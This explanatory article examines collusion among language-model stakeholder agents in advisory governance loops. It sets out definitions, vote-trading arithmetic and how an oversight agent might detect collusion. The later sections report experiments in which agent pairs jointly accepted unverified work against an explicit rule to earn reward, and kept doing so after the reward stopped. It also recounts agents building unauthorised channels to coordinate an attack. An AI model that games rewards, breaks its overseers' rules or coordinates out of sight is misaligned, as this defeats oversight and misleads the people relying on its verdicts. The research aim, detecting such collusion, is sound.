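# Collusion among stakeholder agents in an advisory governance loop, and how it could be detected

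## What is an advisory governance loop?

An advisory governance loop is a cycle in which several software agents, each representing a different party, evaluate the actions that another system proposes, vote on them and merge their votes into one recommendation. The other system makes the final decision and may ignore the advice. A log records every round. *Multi-Stakeholder Alignment in LLM-Powered Collaborative AI Systems* (Uchoa, Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed specification so far. Its Advisory Governance Layer (AGL) advises tutoring software on behalf of students, parents, teachers and regulators. An advisory loop is only useful if the votes reflect the views of the parties the agents represent. Agents collude when they coordinate outside the loop's rules, which could push its recommendations away from their declared purpose while each individual vote looks ordinary.

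The agents run on large language models, programs that learn from huge bodies of text to predict how a text continues, and can therefore answer questions, follow instructions and work through problems. A language model by itself only produces text, so an agent adds other parts around it. *Agentic AI Ecosystems in Higher Education* (Sudarshan, Sisodia and colleagues, 2026) describes how these parts work together in a loop. A perception module turns incoming text or data into a form the agent can use, a memory holds the current conversation and longer-lasting knowledge, the model works out what to do next, and an action module sends a message or calls a tool. The agent then checks whether the action worked. An agent's role, such as "parent" or "regulator", comes mostly from the written instructions and rules it receives, so four agents with four roles may well run on the same underlying model.

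### One decision, step by step

Each stakeholder agent holds the policies of its principal, the person or body whose interests it represents. Uchoa and colleagues sort these policies into four types. Any violation of a hard constraint, such as a ban on sharing student data without consent, produces a vote to reject. A soft preference, such as "minimize screen time before 6 PM", becomes a weighted score that can influence a recommendation but not decide it. Temporal rules cover deadlines and the order of topics. Hierarchical rules state which rule takes precedence when rules conflict, for instance that a school's safety policy overrides a parent's content preferences.

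A cycle begins when the tutoring software generates candidate actions, such as three possible lessons, and broadcasts them to all the stakeholder agents. Each agent privately compares the candidates with its own policies and returns a structured vote to approve, reject or conditionally approve them. The votes go to a negotiation agent, which never sees the policies. It applies the institution's chosen rule for resolving conflicts and sends the tutor a single assessment with risk scores, highlighted concerns and an explanation of how it reconciled the votes.

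The tutor then picks a lesson and is free to ignore the advice. The loop is designed this way because teachers would be unlikely to adopt a layer that overrode the tutor's pedagogy, and because a stakeholder agent that makes a serious mistake then gives bad advice instead of a bad command. If an agent fails, the loop continues with partial input. In a safety emergency, the tutor can bypass the loop and leave the event for later review.

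Once the tutor has chosen, an audit agent records the round, checks it for violations such as a discriminatory policy, and writes explanations for the different parties. An oversight agent also analyses the round as part of a long-term stream of data.

The cycle has no step in which stakeholder agents send messages to one another. The negotiation agent carries out what the design calls negotiation by applying a rule to votes it has already received. Stakeholder agents would have to coordinate some other way, and the design allows at least one. A stakeholder agent may simply stand in for an outside assistant that a family or school brings along, and nothing in the loop governs what these assistants exchange elsewhere.

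### The geometry lesson

Uchoa and colleagues illustrate the cycle with a ninth-grader from a low-income household who struggles with abstract mathematics and does well with hands-on work. The tutor proposes three geometry lessons: one on abstract proofs, one on applications from construction and the trades, and one that combines geometry with art and design.

The student's agent favours the trades lesson and the art lesson because both seem practical. The teacher's agent likes the trades lesson, provided it keeps its academic rigour. The parent's agent flags it because it could steer the child away from an academic track on the basis of the family's income. The regulator's agent rejects it under a policy against socioeconomic tracking. In this example the institution ranks regulatory rules highest, so the regulator's vote removes the trades lesson whatever the other agents prefer. The negotiation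 agent recommends the art lesson, the tutor accepts, and the log records that rules on equity took precedence.

The hierarchy eliminated only one of the three lessons, leaving art and abstract proofs, and the example includes no agent's vote on proofs. The negotiation agent chose art because it judged that art best balanced teaching value against the equity concerns. The design gives no formula for this step.

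### Three rules for conflicts

Uchoa and colleagues offer three settings: a hierarchy, a weighted vote, and consensus. The choice among them can reverse a result.

The AGL's specification contains no weights, so take some invented ones. Count an approval as +1, a conditional approval as +0.5 and a rejection as −1, and treat the parent agent's flag as a rejection. If all four agents have a weight of 0.25, the trades lesson scores

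$$0.25\,(1 + 0.5 - 1 - 1) = -0.125$$

and fails. If the school gives the teacher's agent 0.5, the student's agent 0.2 and the other two 0.15 each, the same four votes give

$$0.2 + 0.25 - 0.15 - 0.15 = +0.15$$

and the lesson passes over the regulator's objection.

Consensus is the least specified of the settings. If it means unanimity, every agent has a veto. The trades lesson would then fail, as it did under the hierarchy, but so would any lesson that only the parent's agent rejected. It is also unclear what happens when no candidate satisfies everyone.

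The rule also determines which agents' coordination could matter. The student's, teacher's and parent's agents might gain a great deal by coordinating against a regulator's rejection under a weighted vote, but they would gain nothing under a strict hierarchy. Uchoa and colleagues list the choice of rule as an open research question, including whether any rule can resist manipulation by colluding agents or by a single party that submits policies in bad faith.

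### What the log holds

The AGL keeps two kinds of record. The audit agent maintains a central ledger, which for each decision contains:

- the candidate actions, with links to the tutoring activity they came from;
- each stakeholder agent's vote (approve, reject or conditional);
- a confidence score for each vote;
- an opaque justification number, which points to a reason without disclosing it;
- the resolution, meaning the recommendation and the negotiation agent's account of how it settled any conflict;
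- the tutor's final choice.

Each stakeholder agent keeps a private local log of its own evaluations, which is cryptographically linked to the central ledger. Typically, the ledger stores a short fingerprint of each local entry, so that an auditor who later gains access to the entry can confirm that nobody has altered it. In the geometry example, the ledger would show that the parent's agent objected, along with a number, while the worry about stereotypes would be recorded only in the family's own log.

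Uchoa and colleagues are not quite consistent about how much information reaches the centre. The audit agent is supposed to catch discriminatory policies, and in the example it writes the parent an explanation that refers to their equity concerns. It is hard to see how it could do either from numbers that reveal nothing. Perhaps some justification text travels with the votes, or perhaps the audit agent can request it (they mention "cross-validation requests" to other agents without elaborating). They also suggest differential privacy, which adds calculated random noise to vote totals so that nobody can work out an individual position from them. These privacy measures protect families but make it somewhat harder to find collusion in the ledger.

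### What falls to the oversight agent

The audit agent reviews individual decisions, while the oversight agent reviews aggregate data over weeks or months. Uchoa and colleagues want the oversight agent to detect policy drift, stakeholders who have stopped paying attention to alerts, "emergent agent collusion", manipulative negotiation tactics, and consistently biased policies from any one agent. It reports what it finds to humans, who decide whether to change the governance framework.

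The design doesn't say how the oversight agent should find collusion. It gives examples of periodic checks for some of the other items, including a weekly check for alert fatigue and a monthly scan for drift, but none for collusion. The geometry story ends with the oversight agent noticing, weeks later, that the system consistently steers students from similar backgrounds away from abstract reasoning. This pattern in outcomes can arise without any coordination. In the geometry decision itself, the system decided against abstract proofs for a low-income student while every agent openly applied its own principal's policy.

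Uchoa and colleagues acknowledge the gap under the heading "Collusion-Resilient Governance". They worry that agents running on the same language model could collude "inadvertently or maliciously", either by producing homogeneous outputs or by coordinating to get around compliance checks. They consider existing defences underdeveloped and call for architectural patterns and anomaly-detection algorithms that would let the audit or oversight agent catch such behaviour in real time. Real-time detection fits awkwardly with the rest of the design, in which both agents analyse decisions afterwards to avoid slowing them down. The passage also conflates similar outputs with coordination, although agents can give similar answers just because they share a model.

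### Has anyone built one?

The AGL was an untested design when it appeared in October 2025. Uchoa and colleagues state that they had not evaluated it with a user study, simulation or prototype. They propose simulations to compare rules for resolving conflict, a prototype on an open-source tutor, controlled studies with teachers, parents and students, and large-scale trials. A year later, there seems to be no published prototype or simulation of the AGL itself, and so no test of its oversight agent.

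The most similar system with reported results is a simulation by Qiu and Gill (2026), in *Voting Protocols as Coordination Mechanisms for Role-Constrained Multi-Agent Tutoring Systems*. Four agents with different teaching roles each proposed a reply to a simulated student. One broke the task into steps, one corrected misconceptions, one kept the student motivated, and one (the metacognitive agent) prompted the student to reflect on their own reasoning. The agents reviewed one another's proposals without knowing who had written them, revised their own, and voted. Qiu and Gill ran 1,200 interactions across 40 tasks, six student personas and five conditions. Four of the conditions used different voting rules, and the fifth was a single-tutor baseline.

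This system differs considerably from the AGL. Its agents represent teaching functions instead of outside parties, they have no private policies to protect, and their vote decides the reply outright. But its results show that the voting rule can affect how often an agent wins. With the same roles and tasks, the metacognitive agent won 113 of 236 tutoring turns under cumulative voting, where each agent spreads 25 points over the proposals, and 43 of 223 under ranked voting. A lopsided record of wins in a vote log is therefore weak evidence of anything until one knows the voting rule.

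Tie-breaking also makes the record harder to interpret. When a second round failed to break a tie, a fixed order of roles determined the winner. This fallback settled 14% of final votes under approval voting and 3% under cumulative voting. Large swings in support were also routine. The proposal that led before the agents reviewed and revised lost in 56% to 70% of turns, depending on the voting rule.

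### Voting agents in blockchain organisations

Proposals for agents that vote on others' behalf are also common in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members hold tokens on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, and use them to vote on matters such as how to spend a common treasury. Jansen and Verdot (2025), in *QOC DAO*, lay out a path from human voting to fully automated decisions, and the middle stage of that path is an advisory governance loop in all but name. (QOC stands for question, option, criteria.) The system identifies the groups that a proposal affects and creates one or more agents for each. The agents score the options from 0 to 100 on a set of fixed criteria, and human members receive the result and decide. An option's total is the sum, over all criteria, of the average weight of the criterion times the average score:

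$$S(o_k) = \sum_j \bar{w}_j \cdot \bar{e}(k,j)$$

Jansen and Verdot also describe a statistical safeguard for the earlier, human stage. It flags, and possibly discounts, any evaluation that lies too many standard deviations from the community's average. This should work better against a lone extreme voter than against a group large enough to shift the average.

They ran three OpenAI models over 102 past votes of one organisation, PowerDAO, and compared the models' decisions with the members'. The test did not involve manipulation. GPT-4-mini agreed with the members 66.7% of the time and GPT-5 only about 52%, mainly because GPT-5 rejected 46 proposals that the members had accepted. The members accepted 70 of the 102 proposals, so a program that approved everything would have agreed with them 68.6% of the time, more often than any of the three models.

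*DAO-AI* (Capponi and colleagues, 2025) found closer agreement in a larger test, in which agents voted on past DAO proposals and matched about 93% of the final outcomes. The test covered 3,383 proposals from eight large DAOs, according to the survey *Toward Web 4.0* (2026). An agent that reproduces past majorities can still be open to collusion.

Live deployment is rare. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey since updated with data to 1 September 2026, classified 855 blockchain projects that involve AI agents and have a traded token. Of the 750 with a usable description, 91 mentioned governance, a DAO, voting or proposals, and 44 did so in a sentence that also named an agent. Of those 44, 23 only gave token holders a vote, and 11 described rules for governing agents. The other 10 describe agents as participants in governance, such as an automated voting delegate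 from Autonolas. Excluding one general-purpose blockchain that barely fits the category, these projects have a combined market value of $50.0 million, about 0.3% of the total for the classified projects.

Even the count of 10 relies on projects' own descriptions, though it also leaves out any project without a token. Shen and colleagues also looked for agents that monitor whether an organisation carries out what it voted for, and found no project that reported having one in production.

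## When does negotiation between agents become collusion?

Stakeholder agents are supposed to form coalitions. A parent's agent that persuades the teacher's agent to accept a shorter evening lesson has done its job, so coordination alone doesn't count as collusion. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) call this the boundary problem and suspect that each domain needs its own baseline for normal behaviour. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) use "AI collusion" to mean unwanted cooperation between AI systems. A LessWrong forum post, *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like*, argues that no more precise definition is available, because good and bad cooperation use the same skills and have much the same structure.

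That may be a fair account of how people use the word, but an oversight agent can't search a log for whatever people would dislike. Three cases help to compare the more specific definitions:

- **An open compromise.** The parent's and teacher's agents agree on a shorter lesson during a negotiation round, and the log records the deal. (The AGL has no such round, but another loop could.)
- **An unrecorded vote trade.** Outside the loop, the parent's agent promises to approve a homework plan this week if the teacher's agent approves a screen-time limit next week. The log shows two approvals.
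- **Shared-model votes.** The parent's and regulator's agents run on one language model and both reject any lesson that mentions construction work. They have never exchanged anything.

### Rewards and punishments

Economists have the most developed definition of collusion. *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2019) defines it as firms using strategies that reward a firm for keeping prices above the competitive level and punish it for departing from them. In the simplest version, each firm charges a high price as long as every firm has done so, and drops to the competitive price once anyone undercuts. A firm that undercut the others would profit now but lose more in future profits. No court enforces the arrangement, so the punishment must be severe enough to deter undercutting, and carrying it out must be in the other firms' interest. High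 prices alone are not collusion, since a government price floor would also produce them.

This definition covers tacit collusion, which agents sustain by responding to one another's behaviour without any stated agreement. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) found it among simple pricing programs that learn by trial and error, in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. The programs could not communicate and were not instructed to collude, but they still settled on prices well above the competitive level. When one cut its price, the others punished it for a while before gradually returning to high prices.

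The pricing programs' collusion was also emergent, meaning that no designer, prompt writer or outsider asked for it. Emergent collusion isn't always tacit, because two agents could make an explicit deal that nobody requested. Tacit collusion can also be designed, for example by programming agents to retaliate without communicating. The AGL's oversight agent has only "emergent agent collusion" in its remit, although a trade that someone wrote into two agents' prompts could produce exactly the same votes.

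Calvano and colleagues insist on evidence of punishment because earlier work found that prices can rise without it. Some pricing programs restricted output, and so raised prices, even more when they had no memory of past actions and could not punish anyone. Calvano and colleagues suspect that those programs had failed to learn a good strategy. A loop's recommendations could similarly drift because its agents represent their principals badly.

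Under the economists' definition, the vote trade counts as collusion if the agents expect to deal again, since only the prospect of future trades stops the teacher's agent from breaking its promise. The shared-model votes don't count, because neither agent responds to the other. The open compromise is harder to classify, because agents that make open concessions every week, and stop conceding to those that never reciprocate, are also rewarding and punishing each other. In a market, comparing prices with the competitive level distinguishes such reciprocity from harmful conduct, but an advisory loop has no competitive price.

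Competition law defines collusion more narrowly than economics does. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act, as courts read it, prohibits agreements to limit competition, and successful cases almost always include evidence of an overt act of communication. Harrington concludes that pricing software that learned to collude by itself would not violate Section 1. Applying this legal test to an advisory governance loop would therefore exempt most tacit collusion.

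### Winners and victims

Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues (2023), in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, offer a general definition for learning agents. They leave out secrecy and intention, because the harm occurs with or without them, and keep the idea of joint benefit at someone else's expense. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, restate the formal version. Let $\pi$ be the rules by which all the agents originally act, $\pi'$ a new set of rules, and $U^i$ the payoff that agent $i$ can expect. The new rules are weakly collusive for a group $C$ of at least two agents, against a group of victims $V$, if

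$$U^j(\pi') > U^j(\pi)\ \text{for all } j \in C \quad\text{and}\quad U^i(\pi') < U^i(\pi)\ \text{for all } i \in V.$$

They are strongly collusive if both $\pi$ and $\pi'$ are also Nash equilibria, meaning that no agent could do better by changing only its own behaviour.

The vote trade meets the weak version whenever both traders gain and a third agent loses. But an open compromise that leaves the student's agent worse off also meets it, and in a real conflict of interests somebody usually loses. Whether the shared-model votes meet it depends on the choice of $\pi$. Compared with agents on separate models, two agents on one model might both do better at a third agent's expense without any contact.

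The LessWrong post also objects that everyone considers themselves the victim. If a monitoring system catches an AI trying to hack a data centre and human auditors shut the AI down, the monitor and auditors have arguably benefited at the AI's expense. A loop that outvotes an agent that has a discriminatory policy would "collude" against that agent in the same sense.

Rose and colleagues doubt that language models have coherent payoffs, and they consider communication essential to collusion. They define a group as colluding if its members communicate and this induces them to take actions that the platform's operator considers harmful. Ideally, removing the communication would also have to stop the harmful action. Testing this requires rerunning events, which isn't always possible, so their working definition requires only a correlation.

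This works fairly well for the open compromise and the vote trade, provided the operator has said which actions are harmful, but less well for the shared-model votes. Rose and colleagues count observing another agent's past actions as indirect communication, so in any loop that shows agents the earlier votes, two agents running on the same model count as having communicated from the second round onwards. Without the causal test, their matching votes could count as collusion.

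### Secrecy and mere similarity

Another option is to distinguish collusion from negotiation by its secrecy. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) defines collusion as secret coordination that deviates from the designer's intended rules and benefits the colluders at others' expense. This definition excludes the open compromise, but it relies too heavily on concealment. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation built unauthorised communication channels and used them to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the discussion under *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like*, investigators found that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to evade detection by humans, yet people readily call the episode collusion. Similarly, agents might leave a vote trade unrecorded only because the log has no field for it.

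Uchoa and colleagues use "collusion" most broadly, and their inadvertent collusion would include the shared-model votes. This usage has some merit, since a loop in which two of four votes reflect one model's quirk has fewer independent opinions than it appears to have. But switching to a different model addresses a shared quirk, whereas stopping a vote trade requires closing a channel or changing an incentive. Idowu and colleagues treat telling coordination from correlation as the fundamental challenge in monitoring, because shared training data or similar architectures can mimic coordination. Monitors would still face that challenge if one definition covered both.

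### The old dispute over vote trading

People have long argued about whether vote trading in legislatures is wrong. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock defended it in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). A majority vote measures how many people favour something but not how much they care. Trading lets voters give way on matters they care little about in order to win on matters they care about a lot. The objection is that two traders have no reason to consider any harm their bargain does to everyone else.

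Both sides can be right, as an invented example shows. Suppose three agents decide by majority. The homework plan is worth 5 points to the teacher, and the screen-time limit is worth 5 to the parent. Each measure takes 1 point from the other adult and 2 from the student. Both measures would fail by two votes to one, but they pass if the teacher and the parent trade votes. The teacher and the parent then each gain 5 − 1 = 4 points, the student loses 4, and the combined total for all three rises by 4.

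Suppose the student loses 5 points from each measure instead of 2. The two adults still gain 4 each, and their agents cast exactly the same votes, but the student loses 10 and the total falls by 2. If every pair made such a trade, each party would gain 4 from each of its two trades and lose 10 from the one that excluded it. All three would end up 2 points worse off, although every trade benefited both partners. The political scientists William Riker and Steven Brams called this the paradox of vote trading in 1973.

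The case for trading is weaker in an advisory loop than in a legislature. The AGL's weighted preferences and conditional approvals are already official ways to express how strongly a principal feels. Hard constraints also aren't supposed to be traded. If a regulator's agent waives a privacy rule to win support for something else, it gives away a protection that belongs to other people.

### A definition for advisory loops

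Collusion in this setting is most usefully defined as coordination among some of the agents that the loop's rules do not allow and that moves the loop's recommendations away from its declared purpose. Idowu and colleagues report that collusion is usually defined as a coordinated deviation from prescribed rules to gain an advantage at others' expense. The definition here is similar, but it refers to the loop's declared purpose instead of an advantage and a victim.

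The rules allow the open compromise, so it isn't collusion. The vote trade is collusion if the rules prohibit private deals and the trade pulls recommendations away from the loop's purpose. If the agents broke the rule but changed no recommendation, a human should probably still hear about it as a breach of procedure rather than collusion.

The shared-model votes are not collusion because neither vote depends on what the other agent does or is likely to do. Idowu and colleagues warn that copies of one model may converge on the same focal point, an option that each picks because it expects the others to pick it. An agent that chooses its vote because it predicts how another copy will vote is coordinating tacitly, even if the two have never been in contact. Two copies could also cast identical votes without coordinating, because both dislike construction work.

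The definition does not require intent or private gain. Hammond and colleagues note that intent is hard to ascribe to basic AI systems, and that agents can cooperate in undesirable ways even when their interests are already compatible and there is no competition to suppress.

Telling negotiation from collusion requires designers to write down the rules and the purpose. The AGL has no rule about what outside assistants tell each other, so they currently break no rule by trading votes. One workable statement of the purpose is that the recommendation should match what the chosen conflict rule would yield if every agent voted only on its own principal's policy. Collusion could then be measured as the gap between that recommendation and the actual one, much as *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measures it as a shortfall from the best cooperative result.

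### What one traded vote is worth

Vote trading is the easiest form of collusion to quantify. Suppose five agents decide by simple majority, and each votes yes half the time, independently of the others. Here, the proposer is the agent that backs a lesson, although in the AGL the tutoring software generates the candidate lessons. The proposer votes yes, so the lesson needs at least two approvals from the other four agents. Five of the 16 equally likely ways those four can vote contain fewer than two approvals, so the lesson passes with probability 11/16, or 69%.

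If the proposer secures one approval by trade, it needs only one more from the remaining three agents. The proposal then fails only if all three vote no, so its probability of passing rises by 3/16 to 7/8, or 88%. That increase is the chance that the trade changes the outcome, which happens when the partner would otherwise have voted no (probability 1/2) and exactly one of the other three votes yes (probability 3/8).

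A regulator's veto changes how valuable each partner is to the proposer. Suppose a lesson now needs both a majority and the regulator's approval, and one of the other four agents proposes it.

| Votes secured by trade | Simple majority | Majority plus regulator's veto |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11/16 (69%) | 7/16 (44%) |
| One ordinary agent | 7/8 (88%) | 1/2 (50%) |
| Two ordinary agents | 1 (100%) | 1/2 (50%) |
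| The regulator's agent | 7/8 (88%) | 7/8 (88%) |

Under a simple majority, the first partner adds 19 percentage points to a proposer's chance of success, whichever agent it is, and a second adds another 12.5. Under the veto, an ordinary partner adds 6 points, a second ordinary partner adds nothing, and the regulator's agent adds 44. The regulator's agent gains much less from a trade. The veto is no obstacle to its own proposals, so one traded vote raises its chance from 69% to 88%, as under a simple majority. It could therefore demand votes on two different lessons in exchange for one of its own, and the other agent would still gain slightly more than it gave up (7/16 against 6/16, if all the lessons matter equally). Vote trading in a hierarchical loop could plausibly take the form of such uneven exchanges with the agent that holds the veto.

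Real agents will not vote like independent coin tosses. If most lessons are uncontroversial and would pass without the trade, a traded vote is worth less than calculated here.

### Blocs, leniency and control of the options

A standing bloc replaces separate bargains with a permanent one. Suppose three of the five agents first vote among themselves and then all vote with their internal majority. The bloc now decides every vote, so two of its members can pass a lesson that the other three agents oppose. Under the same coin-toss assumptions and a simple majority, a bloc member gets its preferred result 75% of the time, up from 69%. An outsider drops from 69% to 50%, because its vote no longer has any effect. The members' gains are smaller than the outsiders' losses.

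Mutual leniency is harder to notice, because it consists of objections that never arrive. Two agents might each soften a rejection into a conditional approval whenever the other's favoured lesson comes up. In the geometry example with equal invented weights, the trades lesson failed with a score of −0.125. Had the parent's agent given a conditional approval instead of its flag, the score would have been

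$$0.25\,(1 + 0.5 + 0.5 - 1) = +0.25$$

and the lesson would have passed.

Agents could also influence which options reach a vote. Suppose the student's agent ranks the three geometry lessons as trades, art, proofs. The teacher's agent ranks them proofs, trades, art, and the parent's agent ranks them art, proofs, trades. By two votes to one, trades beats art, art beats proofs, and proofs beats trades. Whoever keeps one lesson off the list can pick the winner. For example, if the proofs lesson is left out, the trades lesson wins, even though every agent votes sincerely. In the AGL, the tutor controls the list, so agents would have to influence the tutor, perhaps by rejecting a type of lesson so persistently that the tutor stops offering it.

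A coalition that includes the negotiation agent might not need any improper votes. Under a fixed weighted vote, anyone with the votes and the weights could recompute the result and catch a false one. But the AGL gives its negotiation agent some discretion, which it used to pick art over proofs in the geometry example, and lets it write the explanation that the tutor receives. A stakeholder agent that had a private understanding with the negotiation agent could repeatedly win close decisions while the ledger recorded only honest votes.

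## Do language-model agents collude without being told to?

In experiments, language-model agents have broken a shared rule together without being told to, provided that breaking it benefited them. The clearest results come from pairs of agents that check each other's work, which differ from a panel of stakeholder agents with different principals. Experiments with voting agents are closer to an advisory governance loop, but they have found much less behavior that would count as collusion.

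### A rule that no pair could follow

Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) ran the most direct test in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*. Pairs of agents worked through ten tasks in a row, such as testing Python code or querying a database, according to the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita (*Im dłużej i częściej agenty AI ze sobą kooperują*). After each task, the agents exchanged messages, then each submitted a verdict of ACCEPT or REJECT on the other's work.

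An agent could accept only on the basis of its partner's complete raw log, which recorded every tool call the partner had made. These logs averaged 5,289 characters, but each agent could send at most 1,000 characters per task, in messages of at most 200. Agents could never send the complete log, so REJECT was the only verdict the rule allowed.

The reward pointed the other way. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, reuses the same environment and reproduces its prompts. An agent earned 10 points if its verdict on its partner's work was correct, and another 10 if the partner's verdict on its own work was correct. The agents solved between 85% and 94% of their tasks. At 90%, an agent in a pair that always accepts can expect

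$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.9 \times 10 = 18$$

points per task, while an agent in a pair that always rejects can expect 2.

The prompt told each agent to "maximize your total reward while complying with the current verdict policy" and didn't suggest any arrangement with the partner. The feedback was less neutral. An agent that obeyed the rule and rejected correct work was told it had "reached the wrong verdict", then asked to reflect on why it had earned so little.

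Cahyono and Rzeczpospolita each report that, across ten models, both agents accepted at least once in 94% of sequences. Rzeczpospolita adds that mutual acceptance became the norm in 79% of sequences, and that 66% of all rounds ended with both agents accepting.

### Open deals, imitation and silence

Rzeczpospolita reports three ways the pairs reached mutual acceptance, and the most common one differed by model. In 90% of trials, Gemini-3.7-Flash agents agreed in the chat that both would accept, since the full log wouldn't fit. With GPT-5.6-Luna, one agent usually accepted and collected the points, and the other then imitated it (62.5%). Claude Opus 4.6 agents mostly decided separately to ignore the rule, without mentioning this to each other (68%).

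The silent route is hard to detect from messages alone. To find open deals, Shi, Zhang and Yang used a language model as a judge, which had to quote either a commitment from each agent or one agent's proposal and the other's explicit agreement. Agents that take the silent route make no such statements. Their messages would typically contain test results and perhaps an apology that the log is too long, just like messages between two agents that went on to reject.

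In this game, a monitor could still catch the silent pairs by checking verdicts against the rule, because every ACCEPT breaks it. Stakeholder agents' votes can rarely be checked this way. If the parent's agent approves a lesson, a monitor can't tell from the vote whether the family's policy called for a rejection, and in the AGL that policy is private. Silent relaxation would therefore be harder to spot in an advisory loop than in the experiment.

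The silent route, however, is probably not collusion in the sense used here. An agent that accepts raises its expected score for its own verdict from 1 to 9, whether or not its partner also accepts. Two agents that each work this out alone are much like two agents that reject construction lessons because they share a model. The open deals are clearly coordination. Imitation is harder to classify, since the second agent may be returning a favour or may have learned from the feedback that accepting earns more points. The 94% is a rate of joint rule-breaking, only some of which is coordination.

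### After the reward stops or a partner leaves

Cahyono tested whether the behaviour continues after its causes are removed. Pairs of agents played the game with the reward on until they had both accepted twice, and he then saved their full history. He resumed each history several times, changing one thing each time, so that he could compare the same pair under different conditions. He saved 15 histories for each of three models. The table gives the share of later episodes (each a single task with its messages and verdicts) in which both agents accepted.

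| Change after collusion had formed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty for accepting | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
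| One agent replaced, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Both agents replaced, reward continues | 12% | 79% | 16% |
| Both memories wiped, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In 150 episodes per model, pairs that never received a reward never both accepted. Pairs therefore needed the reward to start the behaviour but not to continue it. They persisted just as reliably whether or not they had begun with an open deal.

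The results for replaced agents are the most relevant to an advisory loop, where an operator might remove a suspect agent to see whether the pattern stops. When the reward stopped and an agent with no memory replaced one of the original agents, mutual acceptance ended immediately because the new agent always rejected. But the remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 73% (GPT-6-Luna), 99% (DeepSeek) and 56% (Gemini) of its verdicts. An operator who looked only at joint behaviour would wrongly conclude that the replacement had solved the problem.

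While the reward remained in place, the newcomer gradually learned to accept as well. GPT-6-Luna pairs with one experienced agent reached two mutual acceptances within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. Gemini pairs did so in 13 of 15 runs, compared with 4 of 15, and DeepSeek pairs did so in every run under both conditions. When the newcomer ran on a different model from the experienced agent, the pair still reached two mutual acceptances within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs.

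The behaviour persisted from one episode to the next because the agents remembered earlier rounds. Erasing all of that memory ended mutual acceptance in all three models, but erasing part of it usually did not. When the record of past chats was deleted, mutual acceptance stopped in GPT-6-Luna pairs but stayed at 100% in DeepSeek pairs.

This persistence seems to reflect a belief that a summary is good enough, which each agent could hold alone, rather than loyalty between the agents. In another of Cahyono's tests, an auditor asked GPT-6-Luna agents whether the full log had arrived, and the partner lost 10 points if the agent honestly answered "no". None of the 60 answers from colluding agents was a lie. When the partner admitted that its work might be wrong, colluding agents accepted it in only 2 of 27 cases. When Cahyono lifted the character limit so that complete logs could get through,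 colluding agents across the three models accepted planted faulty work in 2 of 135 cases.

These results come from one game, and they probably overstate how persistent collusion is in general because Cahyono included only pairs that had started colluding within ten rewarded episodes. Persistence also depends on the task. In a small pilot with database searches, GPT-6-Luna pairs nearly always stopped colluding once they learned that the reward had ended, and both agents accepted in 1 of 25 episodes.

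### Agents that vote on laws

*NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025) put agents in a setting that looks much more like an advisory loop. The agents read a legal dilemma about AI. In each of five rounds, every agent proposed a rule, justified it and voted for one proposal, possibly its own. They could see all earlier proposals, votes and scores. They had no assigned roles or ideologies, and no instruction to form alliances. A winning proposal earned 10 points, and tied proposals earned 5 each.

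Hota and Jokinen measured reciprocity as the share of opportunities in which an agent voted for another agent that had voted for it in the previous round. Reciprocity was 0.45 in groups where all agents ran on the same model and 0.16 where each ran on a different one. They interpret the difference as stronger tit-for-tat between copies of a model.

Much of this gap may come from group size. The same-model groups had five agents and the mixed groups had ten, so an agent voting at random would return a given supporter's vote with probability 0.20 in the same-model groups and 0.10 in the mixed ones. Reciprocity was 2.25 times chance in the same-model groups and 1.6 times chance in the mixed groups, which reduces a nearly threefold difference to a factor of about 1.4. Agents in same-model groups also changed their votes less often, in 43% of consecutive rounds compared with 72% in mixed groups.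 Two agents that happen to favor each other's proposals and keep voting for them will score as reciprocating, even if neither is returning a favor.

The evidence for alliances is even weaker. Hota and Jokinen describe blocs as more stable in same-model groups, but their measure of bloc stability is practically the same for same-model groups (0.53) and mixed ones (0.55). They also ran only one same-model group per model for each dilemma, so they report those results without statistical tests.

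The scoring also makes self-voting hard to interpret. If all five agents in a group vote for themselves, they tie and receive 25 points in total, compared with 10 in a round with a winner. An agent that breaks the tie by voting for another agent makes that agent the winner and gets nothing. Self-voting is therefore both the safest choice for each agent and the best result for the group. It was much more common in same-model groups, reaching 87% for Llama 2. The votes would look the same whether the agents were tacitly coordinating on the highest-scoring outcome or each copy of the model preferred its own text.

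### Simulated governments

Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, gave agents the roles of government institutions, such as a treasury, a parliament or a central bank. They built three stylised systems of 21 to 28 agents each: a "communist" one with a concentrated executive, a "socialist" one with an elected parliament and formal roles for labour organisations, and a US-style federal one. The agents had goals and powers suited to their roles, but no points to earn. A separate language model searched 28,112 transcript segments for corruption.

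They conclude that government structure affected corruption more than the choice of model did, unless the model was corrupt nearly all the time. With GPT-5-mini, the judge found at least one governance failure in 87.5% of communist runs, 75% of federal runs and 30% of socialist runs. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the rates were 40% for communist runs, 80% for federal runs and 10% for socialist runs.

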